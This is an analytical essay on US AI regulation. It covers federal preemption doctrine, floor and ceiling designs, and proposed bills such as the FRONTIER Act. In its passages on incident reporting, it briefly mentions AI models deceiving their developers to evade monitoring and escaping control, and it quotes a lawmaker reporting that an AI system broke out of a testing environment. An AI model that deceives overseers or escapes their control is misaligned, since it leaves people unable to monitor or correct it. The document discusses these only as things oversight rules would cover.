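# A Federal Floor with State Experimentation for AI Regulation, Compared with the EU's Comprehensive Law and Market-Led Governance

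## Who can regulate AI, and the main ways to divide the power

A federal country that regulates artificial intelligence must decide what the rules require and which level of government writes them. One proposal, a federal floor with state experimentation, would have Congress set minimum rules for the whole United States and let states or sector regulators go further and try different approaches. The alternatives are a uniform national rule that bars state law, a single comprehensive law like the one the European Union adopted in 2024, and reliance on markets and the courts.

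Congress has not yet decided how to divide the power to regulate AI. As of December 2026, the federal AI statutes in force are narrow, such as the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which coordinates research, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which requires online platforms to remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones. Broader rules are still proposals. In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) reported dozens of bills in the two chambers. In *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, Kelley (2026) described a bipartisan House draft that would set state AI laws aside for three years. States have moved faster, and 38 of them adopted or enacted AI laws in 2025 alone, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal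 Push* (2026). California, New York and Illinois now have laws on the most powerful models, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) discusses.

Nearly all of these laws share some terms. A developer is a company that builds an AI model, and a deployer is an organization that uses it, such as a hospital or an employer. One company can be both. A frontier model is one of the most capable models, and laws usually identify it by the computing power used to train it. The difference between developers and deployers matters for the division of power because a developer usually releases the same model to the whole country, while a deployer often works in one place under one state's rules on medicine, hiring or housing.

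### How federal and state powers overlap

State governments have a general authority, called the police power, to protect the health, safety and welfare of their residents. The federal government has only the powers the Constitution gives it, but its power over commerce between the states reaches most of the modern economy. So both levels can usually regulate the same business, and often do. For example, federal regulators oversee wholesale electricity sales across state lines, while states oversee sales to households.

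Bullock (2025) suggests a rule of thumb in *AI Federalism* that the states' case for regulating is strongest where a problem is local and touches health and safety, while the federal case is strongest where it concerns interstate commerce or national security. AI raises both kinds of problem. North Dakota has banned the use of an AI-powered robot to stalk or harass someone, and Oregon has barred AI agents from using titles such as "registered nurse" (Cato Institute, *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader*). Both laws are ordinary exercises of the states' police power, and it is hard to see why the federal government would need to write either. But Bullock, who opposes sweeping preemption, still thinks that in an ideal world the federal government would be the main regulator of frontier model training.

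### How federal law displaces state law

When federal and state law conflict, federal law prevails, because the Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes it "the supreme Law of the Land". This displacement of state law is called preemption, and courts decide how far it goes by asking what Congress intended. The Supreme Court has sometimes presumed that Congress does not mean to override the states' police powers unless it makes that purpose clear, but the Court has applied this presumption inconsistently, according to the Congressional Research Service's primer *Federal Preemption* (2023).

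Displacing a state law normally takes a federal statute or regulation, not just a president's disapproval. President Trump warned states in December 2025 not to regulate AI, but six months later they were increasingly doing so, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

Preemption is express when Congress writes it into a statute. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 removed most federal control over domestic air travel and barred state laws "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier" so that states would not fill the gap. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that the Act preempted guidelines a state had tried to enforce on how airlines advertised their fares. State laws on airport zoning, pilot licensing and damaged luggage remained in force. Such a clause can look like an order to state legislatures, which the Constitution does not allow Congress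 to issue, so the Court reads it as a right that Congress gave the airlines.

Courts can infer field preemption without an express preemption clause, either where federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves states no room to add to it or where the federal interest is dominant. Nuclear safety is a standard example. A state may not set its own radiation-safety rules for a power plant, even if the plant could easily follow both sets of rules. But the preempted field has limits. In 1983 the Supreme Court let California hold up new nuclear plants until a state agency found that there was adequate storage for spent fuel, because the state's reasons were economic. The following year it upheld punitive damages against a nuclear laboratory over an employee's contamination with plutonium. Bullock concludes from this history that a preempted field rarely, if ever, covers everything states might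 regulate about an important technology.

Conflict preemption covers state laws that cannot coexist with a federal one. In the Supreme Court's hypothetical, federal law forbids the sale of avocados with more than 7 percent oil, and a state forbids the sale of those with less than 8 percent. No avocado could satisfy both, so the state law would give way.

State law also conflicts with federal law when it obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve, but court rulings on this kind of conflict are much harder to predict. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), the plaintiffs claimed that Honda was negligent in designing a car without a driver's airbag. Federal rules then let carmakers choose among several kinds of passive restraint, partly to hold down costs and let the public get used to airbags. The Court held that a state-law duty to install airbags would defeat that plan. Eleven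 years later it allowed a similar suit over a rear seatbelt because giving carmakers a choice was not a significant federal objective in that case. Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, has rejected this part of the doctrine as guesswork about purposes that don't appear in the statute, but as of 2023 they were in the minority.

### Floors, ceilings, moratoriums and savings clauses

A federal floor is a national minimum standard that states may exceed but not undercut. For example, the federal statute on electronic fund transfers, which also covers gift cards, allows state laws that give consumers greater protection than it does.

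A federal ceiling is a national standard that states may not exceed, so that the federal rule is the only one on its subject. For medical devices, for example, states may not impose safety requirements that differ from or add to the federal ones. Bullock points out that this very broad bar comes with an equally elaborate federal system of review. A standard can be both a floor and a ceiling, as the airbag rules turned out to be.

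In the AI debate, a moratorium is a federal bar on state AI laws that puts no federal rule in their place. A ceiling also stops the states, but it gives developers a federal standard to meet. Under a moratorium, the only laws that still apply are the general ones it exempts. The House passed a ten-year moratorium in May 2025, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it that July.

A savings clause is the part of a federal statute that lists the state laws it leaves in force. The one in the federal boat-safety law allows a company that complies with the federal rules to still be liable under state law. How much such a clause protects "will depend greatly on the specific words used", according to a short guide from Duke University (2022). Even good wording may not be enough. The car-safety statute in the airbag case had a similar savings clause, and the Court agreed that it kept the lawsuit clear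 of the express preemption clause but still found a conflict with federal law.

### Where the "laboratories" idea comes from

The argument for letting states experiment usually starts from a sentence in Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). A 1925 Oklahoma law required a license to make or sell ice, and a state commission could refuse one wherever existing plants already met the local need. The New State Ice Company, which had a license, sued to keep Liebmann, who had none, out of the Oklahoma City market. The Court sided with Liebmann. It held that selling ice was an ordinary private business, that closing the business to newcomers violated the due process clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, and that calling the law an experiment did not make it constitutional.

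In a dissent joined only by Justice Stone, Justice Brandeis wrote that one brave state could, if its people wished, "serve as a laboratory" and try new social and economic policies "without risk to the rest of the country".

Brandeis's claim was narrower than its later fame suggests. He was telling judges not to strike down a state's economic policy merely because they thought it unwise. The passage does not address acts of Congress that displace state law, and he wanted the nation as well as the states to have the power to experiment. He also did not promise good results. Some businessmen of the time wanted to limit entry into every industry with too much capacity, and Brandeis wrote that nobody knew whether they were right and that the remedy might be worse than the disease. His faith in trial and error came from science and invention, and he did not explain in the passage how one state's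 findings would reach another. The Oklahoma law was not an obvious example of bold reform either, since it shielded existing ice makers from competition, and Brandeis accepted that it was designed to foster monopoly.

Brandeis has largely prevailed on the power of legislatures. The Court never overruled *New State Ice*, but later cases that accept broad legislative authority over business have effectively superseded it, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann (1932)*. Present-day writers also use his laboratory metaphor to make claims about what states actually accomplish, which need their own evidence. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, counts the states' role as testing grounds among federalism's enduring advantages. Brandeis's claim that states can experiment "without risk to the rest of the country" needs checking too. A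 license to sell ice in Oklahoma City affected people in and around the city, whereas a state rule on how a developer trains a model may change the product that everyone in the country uses.

### The designs

The table sets out the main designs in their pure form.

| Design | Who writes the rules | May local rules be stricter? | Before harm | After harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal floor plus state experiments | Congress and a federal agency set the minimum; states add to it | Yes | National duties everywhere, with extra duties in some states | Federal and state penalties; lawsuits under state law |
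| Federal ceiling | Congress and a federal agency | No | One set of national duties | Federal penalties; state-law suits only where the statute leaves room for them |
| EU-style comprehensive law | The EU's legislature, for all member states | Mostly no, on the subjects the law covers | Bans on a few uses; duties that rise with risk, including checks before sale | Fines and product withdrawals; lawsuits under liability law |
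| Sector-by-sector regulation | Existing regulators of medicine, finance, transport and other fields | Depends on each sector's statute | Approval or safety standards in some sectors, little in others | Recalls, penalties and lawsuits under each sector's law |
| Market-led governance | Companies, insurers and customers, by contract and voluntary commitment; courts, through general liability law | No binding AI rules to exceed; a moratorium would stop states from writing any | Voluntary testing; insurers' conditions | Lawsuits under general law; lost customers |

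Real systems combine these approaches. When Congress deregulated airlines, it left fares to the market and barred states from regulating them. Medical devices have both a sector regulator and a federal ceiling on state rules. Congress could also set a floor for some parts of AI and a ceiling for others. For example, Bullock suggests that a federal law on whistleblowers and developer transparency might displace state laws on only those two subjects.

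### Five yardsticks

According to the Congressional Research Service, supporters of broad preemption usually cite the benefits of uniform rules and the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents cite the value of state policy experiments, what they see as the closer accountability of state and local government, and state courts' role in deterring harm and compensating victims where regulators left a gap. These arguments, together with the problem of timing, provide five criteria for comparing the designs.

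Protection against harm includes both preventing injuries and compensating people for those that happen anyway. It depends as much on how rules are enforced as on how they are worded. Cost of compliance is what companies spend to follow the rules, including the extra expense of following several different ones at once. Who pays matters as well as how much, because a legal bill that a frontier developer could easily afford could keep a small deployer from using AI at all.

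Learning from experience means finding out which rules work. Differences among state rules help with this only if someone measures the results and lawmakers elsewhere pay attention, and these differences also raise compliance costs.

Speed of correction means how long a bad rule lasts, whether it is too weak, too strict or out of date. Bullock agrees with supporters of early preemption that premature regulation can lock in a poor approach, but he argues that an early and final division of authority carries the same danger. Congress is slow to legislate. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI development than before, but warned that legislation might not come quickly. Congress could also be slow to undo a federal mistake, and a state legislature cannot repeal a federal bar on state laws.

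Finally, accountability is whether voters and injured people can tell who is responsible for a rule, or for the lack of one, and do something about it. Opponents of preemption often assume that citizens have more influence over a state legislature than over Congress. They may be right, but two levels of government that share responsibility for a subject can blame each other when something goes wrong.

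## What a federal minimum would contain and who would enforce it

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) details the duties a federal floor might contain. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9925 in July 2026 with five original cosponsors, including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 House draft that would have set aside some state AI laws for three years.

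The July bill would bar states from adding to its rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, so it is not a pure floor. But the same duties could serve as a floor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a revised version from Trahan does not override stronger state laws. The details below come from the July text.

### Which developers the bill covers

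The bill deals with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user. A hiring system that discriminated against thousands of applicants would fall outside this definition.

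The duties increase with the size of the developer.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months | All of the above; publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
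| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period | All of the above; hire a licensed organization to assess its risk controls continuously |

A company must pass both money tests to enter a higher tier. This keeps small firms out, but a laboratory that had spent $20 billion on AI and sold almost nothing would also stay in the bottom tier, with no duty to write a safety framework.

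A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run most of the system and could raise any of these thresholds but not lower them. The bill requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold where it best separates developers that pose catastrophic risk from those that do not, taking account of advances in algorithms and hardware. But those advances could justify a lower threshold. If a better training method produced the same dangerous abilities with a tenth of the computing power, the new model might fall below 10²⁶ operations, and only Congress could bring it under the rules. The money thresholds are less of a worry, because inflation and growing AI budgets push more companies over a fixed sum each year.

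A true floor would let states regulate developers that fall below the federal thresholds. The July bill would not, because its ban on state rules applies to AI developers of every size.

### What developers would have to do

Every frontier developer would publish a report when it released a new model or substantially changed an old one. The report would cover the model's intended uses, any restrictions on it, and the results of any catastrophic-risk assessment. Developers could redact trade secrets and security details but would have to justify each redaction publicly and send the regulator the full version.

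Large developers would also need a safety framework, a published account of how the company assesses and reduces severe risks. It would have to explain how the company decides whether a model has a dangerous capability and whether to release such a model or use it internally. The framework would also have to cover how the company protects the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to copy the model. The Under Secretary would write minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year.

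Companies would still choose their own risk thresholds. But the bill requires a developer to publish its framework and follow it, so breaking a promise in the framework would violate federal law. A company could partly avoid this by changing the promise. The bill does not require the regulator to approve the change, and the company would have 30 days after a significant change to publish its reasons.

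In an annual compliance audit, an outside auditor would check whether a large developer had kept the commitments in its framework. For very large developers, a licensed independent verification organization would also assess whether the framework and the company's practices were good enough. A company could therefore pass the audit by following a weak framework but fail this assessment.

Under the bill, risk controls are acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. A model expected to produce large medical advances could therefore carry a considerable risk and still pass. The bill does not explain how to measure the benefits or the risk, which leaves much of the judgment to the verification organizations and the regulations they work under.

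Each organization would report at least every six months to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it planned to fix any problems, and the organization would then have seven days to judge whether those plans were adequate. The organization would also have seven days to report any new information that undermined an earlier favorable finding. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

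Frontier developers of any size would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had happened. Such incidents include stolen weights, loss of control of a model, and actual harm from a catastrophic risk. They also include a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. The June draft allowed 15 days for ordinary reports and left out deception, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

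The public would learn much less, because incident reports under the bill would be confidential. The Under Secretary would give Congress and the President only anonymized totals, once a year from 2028. Yet Representative Erin Houchin, a cosponsor, said that an AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week and that such incidents should not "stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

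### Emergency orders and penalties

The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to stop or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would take effect as soon as the developer received it and last at most 45 days. The Secretary would normally have to give the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem first, but could skip this step if the danger was too close to allow time for it.

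The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. To keep the restrictions in place, the Secretary would have to issue a final order before the provisional one ran out. If both sides used all their time, only five days would remain to issue it. A final order would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it repeatedly, but each renewal would require a new finding based on current facts.

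An order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, unless the Secretary decided otherwise. A federal court in Washington could review final orders, but courts could review a provisional order before the final one only on constitutional grounds.

These orders would also become the only way for the federal government, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That could rule out improvised measures like the export-control order that took an Anthropic model offline in June 2026. If the Secretary chose not to act, no other federal official could restrict the model on those grounds.

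Each violation of the reporting, framework, audit or verification duties would cost up to $1 million, and every day would count as a new violation, so one continuous violation could cost $365 million a year. That is a little over a fifth of average annual revenue for a company that has only just reached the top tier, but a far smaller share for the biggest companies. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day, with up to ten years in prison for people who did so willfully.

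### A role for states that does not involve writing laws

The bill would let state attorneys general help enforce the federal rules. They could opt in to receive the incident reports that developers send to the Commerce Department, and separately opt in to receive the findings of verification organizations. They could then sue developers for the federal penalties and ask courts to order compliance. If they thought a verification report was redacted too heavily, they could ask the Under Secretary to review the redactions.

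This guards against federal neglect. If the U.S. Justice Department ignored a company that was violating its own safety framework, any state attorney general who had opted in could take the case. But a state could not sue a company while a federal suit over the same violation was under way, and a later federal suit would pause an existing state suit. A slow federal case could therefore delay a faster state one. Only the federal government could issue or enforce emergency orders.

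State enforcement would make the floor more reliable and give voters another official to hold responsible. But it would reveal little about which rules work best, because every attorney general would enforce the same ones.

### Can only the federal government do this?

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, argues that the country needs a federal regulator even though states already have laws on frontier models. He wrote about the June draft, but most of the argument applies to the July bill too. AI may have very serious national-security consequences within ten years, possibly within two. If so, governments may need to regulate it heavily, and only the federal government has the staff, money and constitutional authority to do that. An agency cannot build the necessary expertise in a few months, so it has to start before a crisis.

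Bullock particularly emphasizes rulemaking, an agency's power to issue detailed regulations with the force of law. California requires developers to publish safety frameworks, and Elon Musk's company xAI complies with a brief, general one. Bullock sees no realistic way for the state to demand more. The June draft would have let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for these frameworks.

His other main example is a new Illinois law that requires audits of large frontier developers but gives no agency explicit power to write rules for those audits. The company hires and pays its auditor, who must follow "generally accepted" standards and have "demonstrated competence". Bullock expects auditors to compete for business by being easy on their customers, with little to stop them except the chance of a lawsuit after something goes wrong. He blames this on the state's limited capacity, not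 on how the law was drafted.

Federal licensing could improve those incentives, but the FRONTIER Act shares some of the weaknesses Bullock found in Illinois. The developer would still choose its auditor and its verification organization. For the annual compliance audit, the bill uses nearly the same vague phrases as the Illinois law and does not require a licensed auditor. Only very large developers would need a licensed verification organization. These organizations would be immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, which would remove most of even the weak deterrent Bullock saw in Illinois.

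The risk of losing its license would have to motivate the organization instead. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license if a model that the organization had verified turned out to have inadequate controls, unless the organization had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. That exception gives an organization a good reason to report problems, but it works only if the Commerce Department is prepared to take licenses away.

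Bullock has doubts about that. He noted in July that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns and had not publicly changed his mind. But he argued that a legal framework would still be worth having, because a more willing administration could use it later.

The bill would let a reluctant department delay or weaken enforcement. Very large developers would not have to hire a verification organization until the Under Secretary had licensed one with capacity for new clients. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, but the bill sets no deadline for issuing the first license. The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary and could overrule that official on emergency orders. The June draft authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. The July bill authorizes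 no such funding, and its only fees would pay for the register of developers.

Bullock also complained that, under the June draft, a developer might not have to do much about an auditor's recommendations. The July bill partly fixes this by penalizing a developer that fails to respond to the recommendations, but it doesn't specifically penalize one that responds and then leaves the problem in place. The department's regulations would have to cover when corrective action is mandatory, so the department would again decide how strict the rule is.

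The administration's attitude has shifted since July. Hashim and colleagues reported in December that the White House's SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. This suggests that an administration can decide to act without a statute. A later one could drop the demand just as easily, which is a good argument for putting it into law. On the whole, Bullock makes a convincing case that the federal government could do this work better than a state could, but it is much less certain that it would. If it did not, state attorneys general could sue companies for breaking the rules, but they could not write missing regulations or license the first verification organization.

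### A stricter version

The SAFE AI Act would rely less on outside auditors. In November 2026 its sponsors, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, released an outline that includes safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy, a Utah Republican, said it left room for states to set their own safeguards, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

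A fuller discussion draft followed within two weeks. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

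The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight. In effect, the center could ban fully automated AI research.

Government testing would remove the problem of auditors who depend on their customers for income. But it would need many more skilled federal staff than a licensing system would, and Bullock says the government has yet to build that capacity. That may help explain why most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, although its emergency powers would start almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues consider the 18-month delay the draft's biggest problem, given the pace of AI development.

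Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is more prescriptive than that bill. It would require a license before a developer could release an advanced model, but independent verification organizations would do the testing. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and contains no binding federal safety standards. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups had asked for binding standards written by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The revised FRONTIER Act falls short of that request, even though it would no longer displace stronger state laws.

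### Floors that cover everyday harms

All three bills concentrate on the most advanced models. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report for the Center for American Progress, Alvarez (2025) proposes a broader federal minimum, under which Congress would ban the most dangerous uses of AI, set safeguards for other high-risk uses, and let states do more.

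Alvarez takes many of the ideas for a federal minimum from the states, including limits on abusive surveillance, discrimination by algorithms, and the use of algorithms to set prices. New Hampshire and Oregon, for example, have banned police from using real-time remote biometric identification to watch public spaces without a warrant. Alvarez also wants a comprehensive federal privacy law because it would control what data AI systems can collect and use.

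This floor would protect people from harms that are already common, such as an unfair rejection for a job or an apartment. It would also reach many more organizations than the FRONTIER Act's expensive duties, which fall on a few companies that have spent at least $1 billion. A rule on discrimination could apply to any landlord or employer that buys screening software. But Alvarez describes a direction for policy and does not specify thresholds, penalties or a regulator.

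Child protection is another candidate for national minimum rules. The Future of Privacy Forum counted five major federal proposals on chatbots by June 2026, including the GUARD Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act. The July FRONTIER Act contains no protections for children, though it would let states keep their own laws protecting them from harmful AI use. States could also apply consumer-protection, civil-rights and privacy laws to companies that deploy AI, as long as those laws impose no duties on developers about how they build, test or release models. Bullock argues that Congress would struggle to displace popular state laws on child safety with a bill that offers nothing for children.

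Another option is a general duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators wanted one for AI companies in September, along with federal power to block unsafe models. The Senate draft would also have overridden state AI laws. A duty of care can cover harms that nobody thought to list, although companies may not know what it requires until a court or regulator tells them.

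### Would a weak floor become the limit?

Critics worry that AI companies will shape the federal minimum and that it will then become the most anyone requires of them. The AI Now Institute's *Resist Industry-Written Federal Standards* warns that weak federal standards could work like a moratorium by stopping states from passing stronger ones.

The companies are trying to influence the rules. Alvarez reports that large AI companies and their trade groups asked the White House to preempt state laws and lobbied for the 2025 moratorium. In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considered it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He thought the bill might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now, and could prevent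 stronger regulation later.

The reply to AI Now's warning is that it concerns federal standards that block state ones, while a true floor, even a weak one, leaves states free to do more. If Congress required only a short safety framework, California could keep its own requirements and Illinois could keep its audits. People in states with no AI laws would gain a little, and nobody would lose the protection of a stronger state law.

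That reply is legally correct if Congress makes the states' freedom clear and courts do not find an implied conflict like the one they found in the airbag case. Politically, a weak floor could still do harm. State legislators who think the federal government has dealt with a problem may move on, and companies can argue in every statehouse that the national standard is enough. Bullock's warning about locking in an early choice applies more strongly to the June draft, which would have barred state laws on AI development, than to a true floor, which would let states respond while Congress delayed.

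So far, criticism has made the federal proposals stronger. Between June and December 2026, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors cut the normal deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, and Trahan's revision would no longer override stronger state laws. But none of these bills has passed, and companies will have more chances to weaken them before a final vote.

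## How a statute's wording decides what states may still do

A single clause in the statute would determine whether states could go beyond a federal minimum. Between June and November 2026, members of the House proposed frontier AI bills that would treat state law in four different ways. The choice among them could determine whether California keeps its frontier-model law and whether Texas keeps its ban on building AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material.

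### The June draft

The Great American AI Act draft would have barred, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". In the draft, development meant what a developer does to a model before deploying it, including setting training objectives, training or fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. The draft exempted laws on "post-deployment activities" and "generally applicable" laws, which treat AI like any other product or activity.

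The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan presented this as a limited trade. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the draft would turn the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois into national standards. The office named two other laws the draft would displace, both from California. AB 2013 requires developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942 requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark the images, audio and video their systems generate. State laws on deployment would survive, as would product-liability claims and general laws on civil rights, privacy and child sexual abuse material.

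Bullock thought the draft would displace far more. He was almost certain that it would void parts of Texas's AI law, TRAIGA, which among other things bans developing a system intended to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes. He put AB 2013, some California privacy regulations on automated decisions, and Colorado's SB 189 in the same group. SB 189 replaced Colorado's disputed law on algorithmic bias with lighter requirements.

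A law against possessing child sexual abuse material would survive under the exemption for general laws because it applies to everyone. On Bullock's reading, Texas would lose its ban because it specifically regulates building AI systems.

Bullock worried even more about laws that states had not yet written. He expected growing risks to lead states to pass measures in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that were politically unrealistic in 2026. The June draft would have blocked any of those measures that regulated development.

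### How courts read these phrases

The broadest common wording in preemption clauses is "relating to". Courts have read it to cover any state law that has a "connection with" the federal subject or makes a "reference to" it. The airline statute uses nearly the same words, so courts have read it to preempt state guidelines on advertising fares.

The federal anti-spam law, CAN-SPAM, uses the much narrower phrase "expressly regulates". Under this wording, a state law is displaced only if its text names and regulates the subject of the federal law. A judge can usually apply this test by reading the state statute, without asking how companies would comply.

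No existing preemption statute uses "specifically regulating". Bullock expects courts to place it between the other two phrases and to apply a functional test, which looks at what a state law does in practice. His main example is *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that were unable to walk before slaughter, and a federal statute barred states from adding their own rules on how slaughterhouses operate. The ban was worded as a rule about sales, but the Supreme Court struck it down because it "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". The Court reasoned that a state could otherwise impose any rule on slaughterhouses by rewording it as a ban on selling the meat.

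The same reasoning could apply to chatbots. Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act is one of many state child-safety laws that regulate the companies operating chatbots. If a company could realistically comply only by changing how it trains or fine-tunes the model, a court might treat the law as a rule on development. A requirement to remind users every hour that they are talking to a machine would probably be safe, since ordinary software can do that. A requirement that the chatbot never encourage self-harm is harder to classify, because some companies might meet it by filtering the model's answers and others only by retraining the model. The law's validity could then depend on expert evidence about engineering, and could change as the engineering changes.

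This is a prediction, and Bullock acknowledges that the federal clauses in the cases he relies on were broader than the June draft. Some commentators thought the draft would displace only the three state frontier laws and future laws like them. Bullock replied that if the sponsors intended this, they should say so in the bill, and that doing so would win over most of the AI-safety advocates who opposed it.

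### Three covered subjects

Section 9 of the U.S. House text of the July FRONTIER Act bars any state requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three subjects: what developers disclose about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification of how they manage it, and the reporting of safety incidents to government.

The savings clause protects four kinds of state law:

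- general laws that do not target AI developers
- rules for deployers and users that put no duties on developers
- laws protecting minors from harmful uses of AI
- rules on the AI systems that state governments buy and use

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes the clause as matching preemption to the functions the federal law would take over, and names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as its targets. The Texas ban and AB 2013 would probably survive, because neither is about disclosing, auditing or reporting catastrophic risks. The change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had opposed the June draft, according to her office's *ICYMI*.

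The new wording has its own problems. One is that the word "new" is ambiguous. It could mean obligations that a state adds after the federal law passes, which would leave California's existing frontier law in force, or it could mean any obligations beyond what federal law already requires. The sponsors clearly intended the second meaning, since they named existing laws as targets, and the bill bars states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them. Under that meaning, however, a state that copied the federal duties word for word would add no new obligation, so it might be able to attach its own penalties.

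The part on incident reporting is also broader than its heading, which refers to frontier AI. The text covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", whether or not the model is a frontier model or the incident is catastrophic. This might prevent a state from requiring the makers of medical AI to report dangerous errors. The state could argue that it was regulating those companies as deployers, and a court would have to decide whether a company that both builds and operates a system can count as a deployer for this purpose.

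In another respect, the clause is narrow. A state ban on releasing any model able to give substantial help with biological weapons would not be a rule about disclosure, auditing or incident reports, so nothing in Section 9 clearly forbids it. The state could not require a certificate before release, however, because the clause treats certification as part of auditing. Developers would no doubt argue that the ban obstructed the federal system of emergency orders, but that argument would depend on implied conflict, the least predictable part of preemption law.

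Whistleblower laws also fall outside the three subjects, so the July bill would not take away the protection that California's frontier law gives whistleblowers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticized the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations of the new federal rules.

### The November texts

Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act, dated November 19, 2026, would keep state standards stronger than the federal ones and displace weaker ones. The Senate draft that Stan reported in September took the opposite approach.

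The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published their outline on the same day as Trahan's revision. In a release from her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs said the proposal would let states "adopt stronger protections", while Maloy said it would leave room for states "to set safeguards of their own". These promises differ because a state safeguard can be useful without being stronger than a federal one. It might deal with a different danger or use an untried method. Under a clause that protects only stronger laws, a company could challenge such a rule simply because it was different. The sponsors were still collecting comments on the legislative text, so they could still choose either wording.

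### One example under each text

Suppose each of the four federal texts required large frontier developers to have one outside audit a year, as the FRONTIER Act would. One state requires two audits a year, another requires one every three years, and a third requires companies to stop their chatbots from encouraging minors to harm themselves. The table also includes the moratorium the House passed in 2025, which covered nearly all state laws regulating AI models and systems.

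| Federal text | Could a state enforce two audits a year? | One audit every three years? | The child-safety rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | No | No | No, if the rule applies only to AI |
| June 2026 draft | Not for three years | Not for three years | Uncertain; it depends on whether compliance requires changes in training |
| July FRONTIER Act | No | Probably not, if the state wants a separate audit | Yes, under the exemption for laws protecting minors |
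| Trahan's November revision | Yes | No, because the federal rule is stronger | Yes, because there is no stronger federal rule on the subject |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Yes | Perhaps, but the yearly federal audit would apply anyway | Yes |

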